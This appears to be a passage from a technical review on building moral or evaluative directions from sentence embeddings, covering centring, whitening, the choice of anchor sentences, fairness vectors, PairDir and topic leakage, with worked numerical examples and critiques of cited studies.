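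The crowding is severe in models not trained to compare texts. Parupudi found an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences in GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.98 for four Turkish models before any such training. The crowding varies widely among encoders. Ren and colleagues measured the length of the mean vector as 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder from 2021, 0.59 for bge-base-v1.5 and 0.85 for multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which imply average cosines of roughly 0.04, 0.35 and 0.72. A cosine of 0.7 would be a close match in the first encoder but typical of unrelated sentences in the third. Albayrakoglu and Aydin therefore ranked the theories separately within each encoder, because two of their encoders placed every comparison between a theory and the Act at 0.92 to 0.95.

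A large mean inflates cosines because all the vectors share it. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Subtracting the average embedding from every embedding is called centring.

Centring subtracts the same vector m from every embedding. This leaves the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, unchanged because, as *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* points out, subtracting one pole from the other already cancels the shared offset. Centring lowers every projection score by m · v, which moves the zero point but keeps the order of the texts. If the researcher measures scores from the midpoint between the centroids, centring has no effect on them, because the midpoint moves too.

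Centring on a large body of text is therefore another choice of zero. Ren and colleagues estimated their means from 100,000 sentences of English Wikipedia, so zero would stand for the average Wikipedia sentence, whatever its moral quality. Some encoders accept an instruction in front of the text, and this also affects the mean. For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the mean with an instruction to classify the text had a cosine of only 0.87 with the mean without one. Changing the language mattered less, since the mean over ten languages had a cosine of 0.97 with the English mean. Anchors, new texts and any corpus used for centring should all have the same instruction.

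Two related corrections can change the direction. One subtracts the mean and then normalises every embedding again, which stretches some embeddings more than others. The other projects out the mean, removing the part of each embedding that lies along the mean's direction, and then normalises again. Ren and colleagues compared both with plain centring and with whitening, a more drastic correction, on several hundred tasks per model from a multilingual benchmark. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points.

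| Encoder | Length of mean | Centre only | Centre and renormalise | Project out mean | Whiten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.07 | +0.59 | +0.62 | −5.18 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | −0.14 | +0.40 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.04 | +0.22 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.59 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

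In a wider test on 38 encoders, projecting out the mean clearly improved classification for 29 and clearly harmed it for none, but Ren and colleagues had deliberately added encoders with long means, which they expected to benefit. Even in the favourable cases, the gains are below one point. Projecting out the mean is also risky for an evaluative direction because it removes any part of the good–bad contrast that lies along the mean. In the three-dimensional example, removing the mean of the four anchors would turn the direction by 19 degrees. There is therefore little reason to do more than set the zero point when using a difference of means with projection scores.

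### Dominant coordinates

Embeddings can also crowd together because a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, and centring does not correct this. Parupudi found that one of GPT-2's 768 coordinates held 41 per cent of the variance, so its standard deviation must be about 23 times that of a typical coordinate. With 50 independent anchors per pole, the centroids will typically differ by chance by a fifth of a standard deviation in every coordinate. In the dominant coordinate, that difference is more than four times a typical coordinate's standard deviation, so sampling error could easily outweigh the evaluative contrast.

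The share of variance in the largest coordinate is a quick check for crowding. Parupudi classed a model as crowded if this share exceeded 1 per cent, which made nine of the 19 models crowded and ten well spread. Whether a model had been trained to compare texts by cosine predicted its class well, but not perfectly. E5-Mistral was crowded despite this training, and multilingual BERT was well spread without it.

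In the crowded models, removing the ten directions of greatest variance raised the average rank correlation between cosine and human labels from 0.324 to 0.417. In the well-spread models, it lowered the correlation by 0.014, apparently because those directions held useful information. Removing ten random directions from the crowded models had little effect, so the gain came from removing the high-variance ones.

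A gentler remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) builds axes from sets of opposed adjectives using BERT, and includes versions with standardised vectors. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) standardised the output of nine sentence encoders and then scaled each embedding to length 1. The correlation of averaged GloVe vectors with human similarity ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.62, while the best encoder stayed at 0.70. The gap between the best and worst encoders shrank from 29 points to 9, so much of the apparent difference in quality was due to scaling. Eger and colleagues recommend tuning normalisation for each encoder and task. For a good–bad direction, that would mean choosing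 the normalisation on labelled sentences kept separate from the final test.

### Whitening

Whitening goes further than standardising by also removing the correlations between coordinates. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Average the embeddings of a corpus and subtract the average m from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the results.
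3. Decompose Σ into perpendicular directions, each with its own variance.
4. Divide each embedding's coordinate along every direction by the square root of that variance.

One way to whiten an embedding x, used in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), is to compute Σ^(−1/2)(x − m), where m is the mean of the embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix. Every direction then has variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.

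Unlike centring, whitening changes the evaluative direction. The difference of means becomes Σ^(−1/2)(μ₊ − μ₋), and because the researcher must also whiten each new text, the weights on the original coordinates become Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). This is the formula for the least-squares classifier in the previous section, except that Σ is now the covariance of the corpus instead of the covariance of the anchors around their centroids.

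Whitening divides each direction by the square root of its variance, which enlarges the directions in which texts hardly differ. According to *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, the leading directions made up 66 to 69 per cent of an embedding's length before whitening and only 9 to 27 per cent afterwards. Most of the remaining length after whitening came from directions with almost no variance in the original space. If the good–bad contrast is among the prominent features of a model's embeddings, whitening will shrink it relative to minor details.

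The closest evidence comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, who compared the scores of 301 words on 28 scales with human ratings. Whitening the word vectors lowered the average correlation between the scores and the ratings by about 20 per cent. They attribute this to whitening removing the overlap between people's judgements on different scales, such as the tendency to rate soft things as kind. Removing that overlap might help someone who wants to separate moral evaluation from pleasantness, but whitening removes correlations throughout the space, whether or not they are confounds. Other researchers had proposed whitening for a different purpose, to limit the side effects of steering.

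Results on sentences mostly agree. Whitening lowered the average score of all five encoders in the table above. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that it helped only in judging how similar two sentences are and consistently made embeddings worse for classification. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, tested the 0.6-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 Embedding, released in 2025. They trained linear readouts to predict how many separate statements a sentence contains, and measured the correlation with human counts after controlling for sentence length. Whitening reduced it from 0.40 to 0.36 for the smaller version and from 0.46 to 0.35 for the larger, but made almost no difference for the 2021 MiniLM encoder. None of these experiments used a good–bad direction built from sentences, but they give no reason to whiten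 by default.

Li and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in a pilot, where whitening appeared to raise the correlation from 0.44 to 0.58. The pilot had only 48 sentences, and they had computed the whitening from the same sentences they used for evaluation. When there are fewer sentences than coordinates, this generally makes the cosine between any two of n distinct sentences −1/(n − 1), whatever they are about. They retracted the pilot's results and then computed the whitening from 5,062 training sentences. Whitening a set of 40 anchors by its own covariance would cause the same problem, giving every pair a cosine of −0.026.

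## What the anchor sentences should say

Rescaling and centring cannot remove a difference that the researcher wrote into the anchors. "Everyone was delighted with the prize" mainly describes how people felt, though it may seem as good an anchor for fairness as "The prize was split fairly". The table lists six kinds of anchor, with invented examples and what each is likely to add besides the evaluation.

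| Anchor type | Good pole | Bad pole | What else may enter the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "It was fair." | "It was unfair." | Other uses of the evaluative word |
| Described act | "She shared the prize with her partner." | "She hid the prize from her partner." | The outcome, and how people felt about it |
| Endorsed norm | "We should help those who suffer." | "Those who suffer should help themselves." | The speaker's stance |
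| Questionnaire item | "I keep my promises even when it costs me." | Often none | The subject, and the habit of describing oneself |
| Word list | honest, loyal, kind | dishonest, treacherous, cruel | Vocabulary, whoever uses it and why |
| Model-written sentences | Any of the above | Any of the above | The model's stock phrases and plots |

### Verdicts, acts and norms

Anchors that state only a verdict are the easiest to match, because "it was fair" and "it was unfair" have the same length, tense and subject. But most texts worth scoring contain no verdict. A news report describes who did what, so the method works only if the encoder places that description near the verdict a reader would reach. Evaluative words also have other senses: "fair" can describe weather or hair, and "responsible" is praise in "a responsible driver" but blame in "responsible for the crash".

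Descriptions of acts are closer to the texts a researcher usually wants to score. Researchers could take them from a set of 116 vignettes by Clifford and colleagues. Kirgis (2025) used this set in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* to compare language models with a representative sample of Americans. The vignettes follow moral foundations theory, which divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. One fairness vignette reads, "You see a student copying a classmate's answer sheet on a makeup final exam." People have rated how wrong each act is, and researchers could also use these ratings to fit an axis.

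However, the vignettes describe only violations, and good counterparts are hard to find. Pairing the cheating student with the obvious counterpart, a student who answers from memory, would give a direction that runs from wrong to ordinary, because answering from memory is not especially good. Pairing cheating with something admirable, such as tutoring a struggling classmate, would give two sentences about different activities. Kirgis's survey also includes scenarios that break a social norm without being morally wrong, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Researchers could use these to test whether a direction partly measures oddness.

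In short invented sentences, good deeds usually succeed and bad ones usually hurt someone, so a direction built from them may separate happy endings from unhappy ones. Including a failed rescue among the good anchors and a profitable fraud among the bad ones weakens the link between acts and outcomes.

An endorsed norm expresses the speaker's attitude to a kind of conduct, so norm anchors suit speeches, manifestos and opinion columns, where the aim is to measure what the writer approves of. They suit reports of conduct less well. "The guards beat the prisoner, and the court was right to punish them" describes cruelty but condemns it, so act anchors would tend to lower its score and norm anchors would tend to raise it. Neither score is wrong, but act anchors measure the conduct described while norm anchors measure the writer's attitude to it, so mixing them gives an average that is hard to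 interpret.

### Questionnaire items

Psychologists have already written and tested many sentences that express a trait or a value. Contextualised construct representation (CCR), which Atari and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such sentences from questionnaires as anchors. It embeds the sentences and a text, then scores the text by its similarity to them.

In its basic form, CCR has only one pole. With unit-length embeddings, the average cosine between a text x and the items is x · μ₊. Writing m for the midpoint (μ₊ + μ₋) / 2 between the items and a set of opposed sentences, this becomes:

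x · μ₊ = x · m + ½ x · (μ₊ − μ₋)

Only the second term depends on which side the text falls on. The first measures how close the text is to the subject both sets share, and it can easily be larger. The earlier three-dimensional example had a positive centroid of (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) and a negative centroid of (0.6, 0.4, 0.4). If we add a fourth coordinate for gardening, a bad sentence about money at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has a one-pole score of 0.72, while a good sentence about gardening at (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) gets only 0.64. Subtracting each sentence's similarity to the negative centroid changes the scores to 0.04 and 0.16, so the good sentence now scores higher.

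Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari (2026), in *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers*, set out both versions. They wanted to score 54,614 court records from Istanbul for individualism, collectivism and honour, and represented each construct in four ways:

1. The questionnaire items alone, translated into Ottoman Turkish (25 for honour and 11 for each of the other two).
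2. The items plus five sentences per item with a similar meaning.
3. The same set, contrasted with five sentences per item with an opposed meaning.
4. The sentences of a definition written by an expert.

The added sentences were necessary because court records seldom name a trait like honour and instead show it through relationships and actions. Mutaf and colleagues score each record by taking its average similarity to the aligned sentences and subtracting its average similarity to the opposed ones. When they embed each record whole, and if every embedding has length 1, this score ranks the records in the same order as projecting them onto the difference between the mean embeddings of the aligned and opposed sentences.

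Questionnaire items are also more alike than a researcher might want. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that, in established questionnaires, the average cosine similarity between items for the same construct was 0.07 to 0.15 higher than between items for different constructs. The paper attributes this gap to shared surface wording, but items for the same construct should also be closer in meaning, so the gap doesn't measure how much of the similarity comes from wording. Still, if the items repeat a phrase, averaging their embeddings will preserve its influence.

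Some questionnaires are unsuitable for the more basic reason that their items can mention a subject without evaluating it. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, as Kirgis describes it, asks people how relevant a factor is to their moral judgements. An item that only mentions whether someone suffered, for example, doesn't state whether suffering is good or bad.

### Word lists and generated sentences

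Lists of virtue and vice words are the oldest kind of anchor and are still in use. Kirgis applied FrameAxis to language models' reasons for their ratings of the vignettes. FrameAxis builds an axis for each moral foundation from opposed words, such as "care" and "harm". It then uses the cosines between that axis and the words of a response to measure how intensely the response uses the foundation's language. These scores show which considerations a justification mentions, but they measure approval poorly, because a sentence like "it is wrong to betray a friend" contains a vice word while expressing a virtuous opinion.

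People may also use the same moral words to mean different things. *Lexical ambiguity in political rhetoric* used sentence embeddings to compare liberal and conservative politicians and found this difference between them. A word list containing "freedom" or "fairness" would treat those uses as equivalent.

Word lists may still have an advantage when texts come from different genres. Teitelbaum and Simchon (2025), in *Neural text embeddings in psychological research*, argue that fixed word vectors may generalise better across genres than the embeddings of large language models when the score is a cosine or a dot product. A plausible reason is that a sentence embedding also reflects genre and style, so a questionnaire item and a diary entry can be far apart even when they express the same attitude, whereas a fixed word vector is the same in every genre. A direction from word lists is therefore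 a worthwhile comparison for a mixed collection of texts.

A language model can write hundreds of anchor sentences in a few minutes, which makes it easy to satisfy the noise calculation, but a bias in those sentences can be hard to notice. For example, a model asked for many unfair acts may reuse the same workplaces, first names and sentence openings, and generating more sentences this way would not remove the repetition. If the same model also writes the test sentences, the direction can score well because of patterns that the two sets share. Test sentences written by people avoid this.

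### The fairness vector

In *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness*, Izzidien and Stillwell (2021) made an early attempt to choose anchor sentences on theoretical grounds. They wanted a fairness score for texts that describe a social act. They used social psychology to identify the factors that influence people's judgements of fairness, rather than looking for sentences that mean "fair". Much of the evidence came from variations on the Dictator Game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another. Responsibility was the principal factor, because people act less generously when an experiment reduces their sense of it.

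Izzidien and Stillwell represented five factors by a pair of short sentences each. The wordings below follow a later paper that reused them.

| Factor | Positive sentence | Negative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | "it was very responsible" | "it was very irresponsible" |
| Emotion | "it was joyous" | "it was sad" |
| Public benefit | "it was beneficial to society" | "it was not beneficial to society" |
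| Consequence | "was free to and rewarded" | "was sent to prison and punished" |
| Personal benefit | "it was beneficial" | "it was harmful" |

They subtracted the negative embedding from the positive one in each pair, added the five differences, and scored a test sentence by its cosine with the total. The total points the same way as the difference of means. Multiplying out the dot product shows that each score is a sum of five comparisons:

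x · [(p₁ − q₁) + … + (p₅ − q₅)] = (x · p₁ − x · q₁) + … + (x · p₅ − x · q₅)

None of the ten sentences contains the word "fair", so the method relies on descriptions of fair acts resembling descriptions of responsible, joyful, beneficial and rewarded ones. They often do, but exceptions are easy to construct. Sending a guilty man to prison can be fair, yet the consequence pair pushes a sentence about it towards the unfair end. The same pair would push a sentence about promoting a corrupt official towards the fair end, although the promotion is unfair.

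On sentences that people had judged fair or unfair, the vector reached an F1 of 81.0, while the single pair "it was fair" and "it was unfair" reached only 55.2. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of sentences labelled fair that really are fair with the share of fair sentences that the method finds. The obvious anchors did badly, since labelling every sentence in a balanced set as fair would score 66.7 on the usual one-class version of F1.

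The reported test set has 200 sentences, but the confusion matrices, which count the right and wrong labels, add up to 190. The discrepancy is too small to change the result. If we treat F1 as roughly equal to accuracy, the vector labelled about 154 of the 190 sentences correctly. Even if it had mislabelled all ten missing sentences, its accuracy would be 77 per cent, still far above that of the single pair.

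The psychological factors may explain why five pairs did better than one, but five pairs would probably do better whatever their content. In the invented example used earlier for matched pairs (D = 0.3, s = 0.8 and r = 0.75), moving from one pair to five raises the cosine with the true direction from 0.47 to 0.76. F1 also depends on where the cut between fair and unfair falls, and a badly placed cut can make F1 low even when the ranking is good. A fairer test would compare the five factor pairs with five verdict pairs, such as "it was just" and "it was unjust", and place the cut in the same way for both.

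### Was it measuring sentiment?

Three of the five pairs contrast pleasant things with unpleasant ones (joy and sadness, reward and prison, benefit and harm), so the vector might measure only sentiment. Izzidien and Stillwell compared their scores with those of VADER, a tool that rates sentiment using a scored word list and grammatical rules. The correlation was 0.66, which they took as a sign that the vector measures more than sentiment.

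The correlation does not establish that, because two imperfect measures of sentiment could produce the same result. Squaring 0.66 gives 0.44, so the two sets of scores share 44 per cent of their variance, but some of the remaining 56 per cent is measurement error. If two tools measure the same quantity and each has a correlation of 0.81 with it, with independent errors, their correlation with each other will be 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.66. VADER in particular is likely to miss sentiment that a sentence conveys without emotional words.

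The test sentences do little to show whether the vector measures fairness or sentiment, because many of the unfair ones describe violence, which a pure sentiment score would also rate as negative. It would be more informative to test how well VADER alone sorts the same sentences, and how the vector does on sentences where fairness and sentiment differ. For example, "The judge wept as she gave the lawful sentence" is sad but fair, while "the cousins celebrated the job he had quietly arranged for them" is happy but unfair. Any evaluative direction could be tested against sentiment, but this one needs it more than most because one of its pairs is openly about emotion.

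### The same pairs on OpenAI embeddings

Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, applied the five pairs to 1,536-number embeddings from OpenAI. The aim was to show the shape of the embedding space as a graph:

1. Project every sentence on the fairness direction.
2. Cut the range of scores into overlapping intervals.
3. Within each interval, group the sentences whose full embeddings are close together, and draw each group as a node.
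4. Draw a line between two nodes if they have a sentence in common.
5. Colour each node by its fairness score.

The colours for fair and unfair appeared in different parts of the resulting graph. Fitz concluded that the embeddings divide into two regions, for fair and unfair judgements, and that the model had developed a moral dimension during training.

The graph cannot support this conclusion, because Fitz sorted the sentences by fairness score before drawing it. Two groups can share a sentence only if they come from overlapping score intervals, so sentences with very high and very low scores can never be directly connected. The colours separate for the same reason. If Fitz had sorted and coloured the sentences by length, the graph would have run from short sentences to long ones, and a shortage of medium-length sentences could have split it in two.

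A second picture, coloured by human judgements of fairness, is more informative because those labels were not used to build the graph. Fitz compares the two pictures by eye and gives no accuracy figure. Fitz also does not compare the direction with another, such as one for sentiment or a random one, or provide a graph from an untrained model to support the claim about training. The description of the graph is inconsistent, since Fitz writes both that a single cluster of ambiguous sentences links the two parts and that no lines connect them. The study shows that the recipe runs on a newer encoder, but does not establish whether the five pairs work any better there than "it was fair" and "it was unfair".

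### Negated anchors

Putting "not" into the positive anchor is the quickest way to write a negative one and keeps every other word the same, but the two anchors may then have similar embeddings. In Izzidien and Stillwell's measurements, "responsible" had a similarity of 0.89 with "not responsible", compared with 0.65 with "irresponsible".

Two unit-length vectors with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. The similarity of 0.65 gives a distance of 0.84, and 0.89 gives 0.47. The negated pair is therefore only 56 per cent as far apart as the other pair, and would count for correspondingly less in a plain sum of differences. One pair in the fairness vector also uses negation, contrasting "beneficial to society" with "not beneficial to society".

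The small difference within a negated pair is a problem because it includes the word "not" as well as the evaluation. If all the negative anchors contain "not" and none of the positive ones do, the direction partly measures negation, and adding more anchors of the same kind will not fix this. "She did not steal the wallet" would then score lower because it contains "not". Including negations at both poles, for example by adding "he did not lie" to the good anchors, lets the effect cancel out.

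*Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022) sets out a test for this problem in an encoder. Two questions that ask the same thing in different words should be more similar than two that ask different things in nearly the same words. By that standard, "not responsible" should be closer to "irresponsible" than to "responsible". Part of the high similarity may be legitimate, because "not responsible" can also mean "not to blame", which "irresponsible" does not mean. A pair such as "honest" and "not honest" would be a cleaner test.

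These similarities date from 2021, and encoders have changed a lot since. Anyone planning to use negated anchors can embed a few dozen such triples with their intended encoder and see whether the opposite or the paraphrase comes out closer. The check also matters for scoring, because if an encoder barely distinguishes "she lied" from "she did not lie", even well-written anchors cannot give the two sentences very different scores.

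### How much the choice of pairs matters

The difference between 55.2 and 81.0 is large for a change of ten short sentences. Word axes are also sensitive to the choice of words. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' test, the she–he axis did much better than the Mary–John axis.

Boutyline and Johnston (2023), in *Forging Better Axes*, looked for a statistic that would identify bad pairs in advance. *Juxtaposing "Anchor" Terms*, a guide to the text-analysis package text2map, explains that their preferred statistic, PairDir, measures how nearly parallel the pairs' difference vectors are. Boutyline and Johnston found that PairDir consistently explained the accuracy of an axis better than other measures of reliability did.

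The guide applies PairDir to eight pairs that earlier researchers had used for a scale from soft to hard, with the same kind of Google News word vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues used:

| Pair | PairDir |
|---|---|
| soft–hard | 0.30 |
| softest–hardest | 0.26 |
| softer–harder | 0.23 |
| supple–tough | 0.19 |
| fluffy–firm | 0.14 |
| pliable–rigid | 0.12 |
| mushy–solid | 0.11 |
| delicate–dense | 0.00 |
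| Average | 0.17 |

The pair delicate–dense contributes nothing to the common direction because the opposite of delicate is sturdy, and the opposite of dense is sparse. If each pair's value is its average cosine with the other seven, dropping delicate–dense raises the average from 0.17 to 0.23. But the three highest values belong to forms of the same two words, so repetition can give a set a high PairDir. Anchor sentences that all use one template would have the same problem.

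To replace "delicate" as the opposite of "dense", Boutyline and Johnston tried about 100,000 words, kept the 100 that gave the highest PairDir, and then looked through those for one that made sense. The guide's small demonstration shows why the last step is needed. Among 100 random words paired with "dense", "vomitous" had the highest PairDir, at 0.06, and "doosras", a term from cricket, came second, both scoring higher than "delicate".

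The same anchors can also work with one encoder and fail with another. Mutaf and colleagues checked their contrast scores against 440 court records that three annotators had labelled for each trait. They report AUC, the probability that a record with the trait scores above a record without it, so 0.5 is chance. The first two encoders in the table had no training in comparing texts, and the other three had further training on matching court records to their summaries.

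| Encoder | Honour | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| OTA XLM-RoBERTa, before training | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| OTA-XLM-RoBERTa, after training | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| OTA-BERTurk | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| OTA-EmbeddingGemma-2 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

An AUC of 0.28 means that the scale ranked individualism backwards, with records that showed signs of it scoring lower than records that didn't in 72 per cent of comparisons. The confidence interval, 0.21 to 0.36, excludes the 0.5 expected by chance. The same sentences gave an AUC of 0.71 with BERTurk, but BERTurk ranked honour backwards. A language model given a few labelled examples identified individualism with a balanced accuracy of 0.83, so the records did contain the information. The results for collectivism are harder to interpret because one annotator found it in 205 records and the other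 two in only 29 and 73.

### Rules for writing and checking anchors

1. Match the form of the anchors to the texts. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) compared 702 questionnaire items and definitions by their embeddings. Most had a nearest neighbour in the same domain, such as depression or personality. The main exception was a personality test written as pairs of adjectives: 70 per cent of its items had a nearest neighbour in another domain, mostly the one-word item names of clinical rating scales. Three-word verdicts may likewise be poor anchors for scoring paragraphs.

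2. Decide whether the score should reflect conduct or the writer's opinion of it, and use described acts for one and endorsed norms for the other. Kirgis's word axes can show that a justification uses the language of care without showing what the writer approves of.

3. Write a bad pole instead of relying on similarity to the good one, and match each pair by topic. The one-pole score in the CCR formula contains the shared subject in full.

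4. Name the bad act directly. "She lied" is a better partner for "she told the truth" than "she did not tell the truth" is, at least until the encoder has passed the test with negated triples.

5. Use several short templates instead of one long list, because Noël's directions from different phrasings of the same contrast agreed only loosely.

6. Calculate how parallel the pair differences are, reread the pairs that stand out, and choose replacements by meaning. In a varied set of sentences, a low value can also come from a pair that covers a part of the concept the others miss.

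7. Test the direction on labelled texts of the kind it will score, once for every encoder. Success with the anchors themselves is a poor substitute. Using OTA-BERTurk's embeddings, a classifier assigned questionnaire items and their paraphrases to the right trait 90 per cent of the time, but the same encoder's AUC for individualism in real court records was 0.54. If the texts come from several sources, each needs its own check. *From prediction to measurement*, by Gabriel Bonnin and co-authors, treats transfer from one domain to another as a necessary sign, though not a sufficient one, that a score measures the intended concept and not something correlated with it.

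## Matching anchors by topic

If the good anchors describe charity work and the bad ones describe crime, the difference of means separates charity from crime as well as good from bad, a problem called topic leakage. A sentence about a treasurer stealing from her charity may then score as good, and one about a burglar returning stolen jewellery may score as bad.

### How topic enters the direction

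As an approximation, treat an embedding as the sum of an evaluation vector (e₊ or e₋), a vector uₜ for its topic t, and noise. If aₜ is the share of good anchors about topic t and bₜ the share of bad anchors about it, then, leaving out the noise:

μ₊ − μ₋ = (e₊ − e₋) + Σₜ (aₜ − bₜ) uₜ

The sum over topics is the leakage, which is zero when every topic has the same share at both poles. The table uses invented values, with the evaluation vectors 0.3 apart, the vectors for charity and crime 0.6 apart, and the two differences at right angles.

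| Good anchors about charity | Bad anchors about charity | Cosine with evaluation | Cosine with topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the first two rows, the thieving treasurer scores above the repentant burglar. In the third, they are in the right order, but only by a small margin.

The two sentences in a matched pair share a topic but sit at opposite poles, so subtracting one from the other cancels the topic vector: (e₊ + uₜ) − (e₋ + uₜ) = e₊ − e₋. The average difference is the same however the anchors are paired, so two unpaired sets with the same mix of topics would also avoid the leakage. Pairing makes the balance easier to check, and it requires fewer anchors because the sentences in each pair share noise.

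Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created topic leakage. They sorted examples of ten concepts into five topic groups and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single group. Their basic direction ran from the average of all the concepts' means to the mean of the target concept. With the skewed set, this direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the topic accounted for essentially all of the loss. A researcher who lists kind deeds for one pole and crimes for the other could easily produce a skew this extreme.

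### Writing matched pairs

In the strictest pairs, the two sentences differ only in the word that carries the concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) has a language model write 25 pairs of this kind for a concept such as gender or formality. Sentence structure, profession and domain vary from pair to pair so that the direction doesn't reflect any one kind of sentence. For good and bad conduct, one pair might be "The nurse reported the error" and "The nurse concealed the error", and the next might be two questions about a builder.

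Many moral differences can't be expressed by changing one word. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, matched sentence structure instead. They took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates and had GPT-4o imitate each one twice, once with a concept such as ambition or envy and once without it. In one template, a Miss Anstice wants some girls to understand something. The version with ambition was *"I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently*, and the version without it was *"I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty*. The two sentences have a similar form and subject, but the speaker, verb and claim all differ, so this pair adds more noise than a one-word swap would.

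Generated sentences don't always match their intended labels, so Abdelwahab and colleagues had a language model relabel every sentence. They first refined its prompt until the model agreed with more than 90 per cent of at least 360 human labels. They then kept only pairs whose two sentences received opposite labels, which also kept each template equally common at both poles.

### What survives the subtraction

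Subtraction removes only what the two sentences share. Recurring differences in length, register or a generating model's style remain, and averaging doesn't remove them either.

A text's length alone can change its embedding. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths, which kept their authors and topics fixed. As length increased from 10 to 150 words, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences. It also rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, which was trained to compare them, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet, which was too. Longer comments also lay closer to the average embedding in DeBERTa and BGE, so good anchors that are longer than the bad ones would tilt a direction towards that average.

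*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for another encoder. Across 4,410 examples, the correlations between the embedding's coordinates and relative text length centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. But if the examples were independent, chance would give a standard deviation of only about 0.015. The result is consistent with many coordinates depending weakly on length, and a direction that combines those coordinates could pick up that dependence.

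Liu and Shu tested for the effect of length by replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length, which reproduced 81 per cent of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal forums. A researcher can easily adapt this test by replacing every anchor with an unrelated sentence of equal length and recomputing the direction. A high cosine similarity between the new and original directions would suggest that length accounts for much of the original.

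Rewording can move an embedding further than a change of fact. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared passages with two altered versions, one with the same facts in a different style and one with the same wording except for a changed fact. In a small encoder (80 million parameters), the version with the wrong fact was closer to the original in 99.58 per cent of 8,327 cases. Its average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992, compared with 0.827 for the restyled version, or distances of about 0.13 and 0.59. The restyled passages were also about five times as long on average, so style was not the only cause. Even so, a consistent difference in style between the poles could easily outweigh a subtle difference in conduct.

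Such a difference arises when people write one pole and a language model writes the other. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a single direction in a language model's activations that separates machine-written from human-written text. Finding it needed only 10 to 100 examples, and texts with more AI editing scored higher along it. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports a similar separation in a RoBERTa encoder's embeddings, where the average cosine distance was 0.30 between machine-written texts, 0.47 between human-written texts and 1.60 between the two groups. Having the same model write or paraphrase both poles avoids this problem.

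Another remedy is to include every style at both poles. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined classifiers meant to detect when a language model is being tested. When the tests looked like benchmark questions and the ordinary requests were casual, the classifiers reached almost 100 per cent accuracy from the format alone. The paper then put benchmark-style and casual texts in both categories, so format no longer predicted the label. Anchor sentences about conduct would likewise include both formal reports and casual messages at each pole.

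### Medical risk in patients' queries

Řeháček and colleagues applied matched pairs to queries that patients had typed into a Czech cancer centre's website. Their *CG-Probes* grade medical risk rather than conduct, but they are built the same way and use current encoders. The researchers worked with oncologists to define three axes, each with grades 0, 1 and 2.

| Axis | What it grades | Example of grade 0 | Example of grade 2 |
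|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Reported physical symptoms | "I have a cough." | "My face is swollen can't breathe." |
| Psychological urgency | Expressed distress, up to suicidal intent | "What are the side effects of radiotherapy?" | "I no longer want to live." |
| Topic sensitivity | The emotional weight of the subject, whatever the tone | "Where do I go for screening?" | "How do I tell my children about the diagnosis?" |

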